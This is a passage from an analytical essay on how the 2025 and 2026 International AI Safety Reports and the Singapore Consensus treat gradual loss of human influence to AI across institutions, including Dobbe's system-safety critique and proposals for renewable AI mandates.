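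A more concrete example is that AI developers increasingly use AI to evaluate and oversee their own models. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) warns that this could erode a developer's understanding of how its risk management works, and calls it a key risk factor for loss of control. The developer would then resemble the benefits agency whose staff could no longer judge an application, except that its AI would oversee other AI.

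They also propose ways to measure how far AI has taken over research and development. A company could record how research effort divides between people and AI, and how much of the research budget goes to capital. Similar figures for ports, broadcasters and ministries would show where people's participation was shrinking. These figures would be easier to collect than a direct measure of influence, but they would not show whether people had lost influence, because a few people can still make the important decisions.

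The Singapore Consensus is a weak precedent for the Safety Report in one respect. It is a research agenda, so it can include a subject because nobody has studied it properly, but the Safety Report is a scientific assessment and needs findings to assess. The Consensus also passes none of the five tests in full. It describes cumulative erosion in one sentence and offers some mitigations, but it has no section on the subject and doesn't weigh the evidence.

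### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, raised a broader objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), about a week after the January 2025 report came out. The paper draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that manages hazards across machines, operators, managers and rules. The field's central idea is that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, and that nobody can establish it by examining one component.

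By that standard, the report's definitions were too narrow. Dobbe points out that its glossary described a system as models plus other components, such as interfaces and content filters, and left out the people who use it. The glossary also defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs. In the hypothetical country, the outputs are a good shift plan, a popular television programme and a competent draft regulation, so all the harm comes from what the institutions do around them.

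Dobbe also distinguishes safety from reliability. A facial recognition system can identify people accurately and still cause serious harm if somebody uses it to persecute them. Conversely, aviation stays safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because pilots train for unexpected weather and get updated measurements. Unlike the port example, the facial recognition example involves bad intentions, but it supports the same conclusion about testing, that improving a component does not necessarily improve what people do with it.

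Dobbe's discussion of software built by outsiders comes closer to a loss of influence. When many products rely on a general-purpose model from another company, the programmers are far removed from the experts, users and other people who understand the setting. He argues that this makes it harder for those people to keep control over vital systems. Even if nothing malfunctions, a docker who knows that a shift plan is dangerous in high winds can't change the model and may have no way to reach anybody who can.

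System safety would help the port more than the country. Engineers usually start with a system whose parts serve a common goal, such as getting passengers to their destination alive, and derive requirements from that goal. A port could require that dockers be able to object to a plan before it takes effect. A country has no single goal of that kind. Some residents may be glad that the ministry's meetings have ended, and engineers have no special authority to decide whether this is a hazard. Cumulative erosion also spreads across many organisations, so each could meet its own safety requirements while people's overall influence declined.

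Dobbe criticises the 2025 report for listing risks without considering whether the list was complete or explaining how the writers agreed on it. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete, but Bengio's foreword doesn't describe how the team chose which subjects to include. An outside reader therefore can't tell whether anyone proposed a section on cumulative erosion.

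The 2026 report looks somewhat less technical. In January 2025, the chapter on managing risk was titled "Technical approaches to risk management". A year later it was titled "Risk management" and included institutional challenges and societal resilience. The acknowledgements list Dobbe as an informal reviewer, and one of the four core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had written a paper on hazard analysis with him. The writers therefore had people with a background in system safety to consult, though this doesn't show that Dobbe's critique caused the changes.

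### Resilience to shocks and to slow change

Measures that act on institutions fit most naturally in the 2026 report's section on societal resilience, which is about eight pages long. The January 2025 report had no such section.

In the summary, Bengio and colleagues write that other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents, so society needs resilience to "absorb and recover from these shocks". Their examples are stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats. The introduction refers slightly more broadly to "shocks and harms". Going by these descriptions, the resilience section is mainly about events that disrupt society, although "harms" could include slower processes.

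A shock usually happens at an identifiable time. If an electricity company's control room fails, its engineers know what they have lost and can tell when they have restored it. The residents' groups in the hypothetical country lost their influence over many years, so they have no incident to report and no agreed earlier state to return to. Residents who grew up after the meetings ended may not know that the ministry once held them.

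The examples in the summary would therefore help to different degrees. Stronger power grids keep the port's AI running, which is useful to everyone but doesn't give the dockers a say. If the broadcaster labelled every programme as AI-generated, viewers wouldn't be deceived, but they still wouldn't have any part in making them.

Institutional capacity is more promising. A ministry whose officials can draft regulations themselves will cope better if its AI fails, and those officials can also overrule the AI when it works. But a capacity meant for emergencies may be too small for regular oversight. Five experts on call might keep a ministry running for a week without its AI, but they would be far too few to question hundreds of drafts a year.

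In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues take a wider view of resilience, which they attribute to the Safety Report. They say society should identify and resist AI risks, absorb and recover from their effects, and adapt. Adaptation could include responding to slow change. They also expect some disruptions to cascade through society. This is closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk than to gradual disempowerment, which needs no crisis.

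Measures against slow erosion would have to work without an incident to trigger them. A council could give AI systems decision-making powers that lapse every four years unless residents vote to renew them. Nobody would have to prove that the systems had caused harm, and residents would regularly have an occasion to consider what they had handed over. The votes would cost money, might become a formality, and would not apply to a private port or broadcaster. But unlike stronger power grids and detection tools, a measure like this is aimed at the problem in the test case.

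### Reasons for the missing section

The reports' categories may explain why no section covers cumulative erosion. Malfunctions are about what AI systems do wrong, and the systemic risks are divided into subjects such as work and autonomy. Cumulative erosion affects work, culture and government together, so writers on each subject can reasonably leave it to another section. Writers on labour can leave out political leverage, and writers on loss of control can refer readers to the section on autonomy, which can list the wider effects as a gap in the evidence.

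The yearly format may add to this. Sections of the 2026 report describe what has changed since the previous one, which works better for a new cyberattack than for a loss of 5 per cent, because the writers could fairly judge a loss that small to be minor in any single year.

The evidence may instead justify only a few sentences. The existing research is mostly theory, simple models and studies of individuals, and a full section might have made the claim look better established than it was. The 2026 report also dropped its sections on privacy and the environment, which had far more evidence behind them, so it did not single out cumulative erosion.

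The narrower scope can't explain how the January 2025 report treated cumulative erosion, because that report covered thirteen risks, including copyright infringement. Timing explains some of it, since the writers finished the report the month before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. But they already cited Kasirzadeh, as well as Critch and Russell, so the subject was not entirely new to them.

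The writing group had certainly come across the argument by 2026. The 2026 report cites Kulveit and colleagues in the section on autonomy, though for the narrower point about lost skills and oversight. Two of that paper's six authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, were in the 24-member writing group, as was Kasirzadeh. None of the three had been in the group for the January 2025 report. Their membership makes it unlikely that the group left out a section because it hadn't heard of the argument, but it doesn't show who wrote which passage or whether any of the three wanted a longer one. Bengio and colleagues also state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor.

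The reports have sometimes included risks despite weak evidence. Loss of control had its own section in the May 2024 report, when there was little evidence beyond mathematical models and early experiments. In the 2026 introduction, Bengio and colleagues accept that the evidence for some risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. They also give poor scientific understanding as a reason to concentrate on emerging risks. The evidence for cumulative erosion in 2026 was arguably not much weaker than the evidence for loss of control two years earlier. Unlike cumulative erosion, however, loss of control also had a long research tradition and a clear place in the Bletchley Declaration.

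Evidence can also be scarce because few people have looked for it. The Singapore Consensus describes work on AI's effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized" and warns that waiting for clear evidence can lead to systematic neglect of some risks. It mentions an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. Researchers might find similar early signs of declining influence, such as fewer public consultations or fewer objections that change a decision, but they would first have to agree on what to look for.

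The state of the evidence and the narrower scope are good reasons to omit a full section in 2026, but not to omit a definition, which takes one sentence and doesn't commit anyone to a view on how likely the risk is. Without one, a policymaker may not realise that the footnote on passive loss of control, the sentence on income shifting to owners of capital and the passage on eroded autonomy could all relate to the same process. The three categories didn't rule out a definition either. The 2026 report added human autonomy as a new systemic risk without changing them, and it could have included a paragraph on collective influence beside it.
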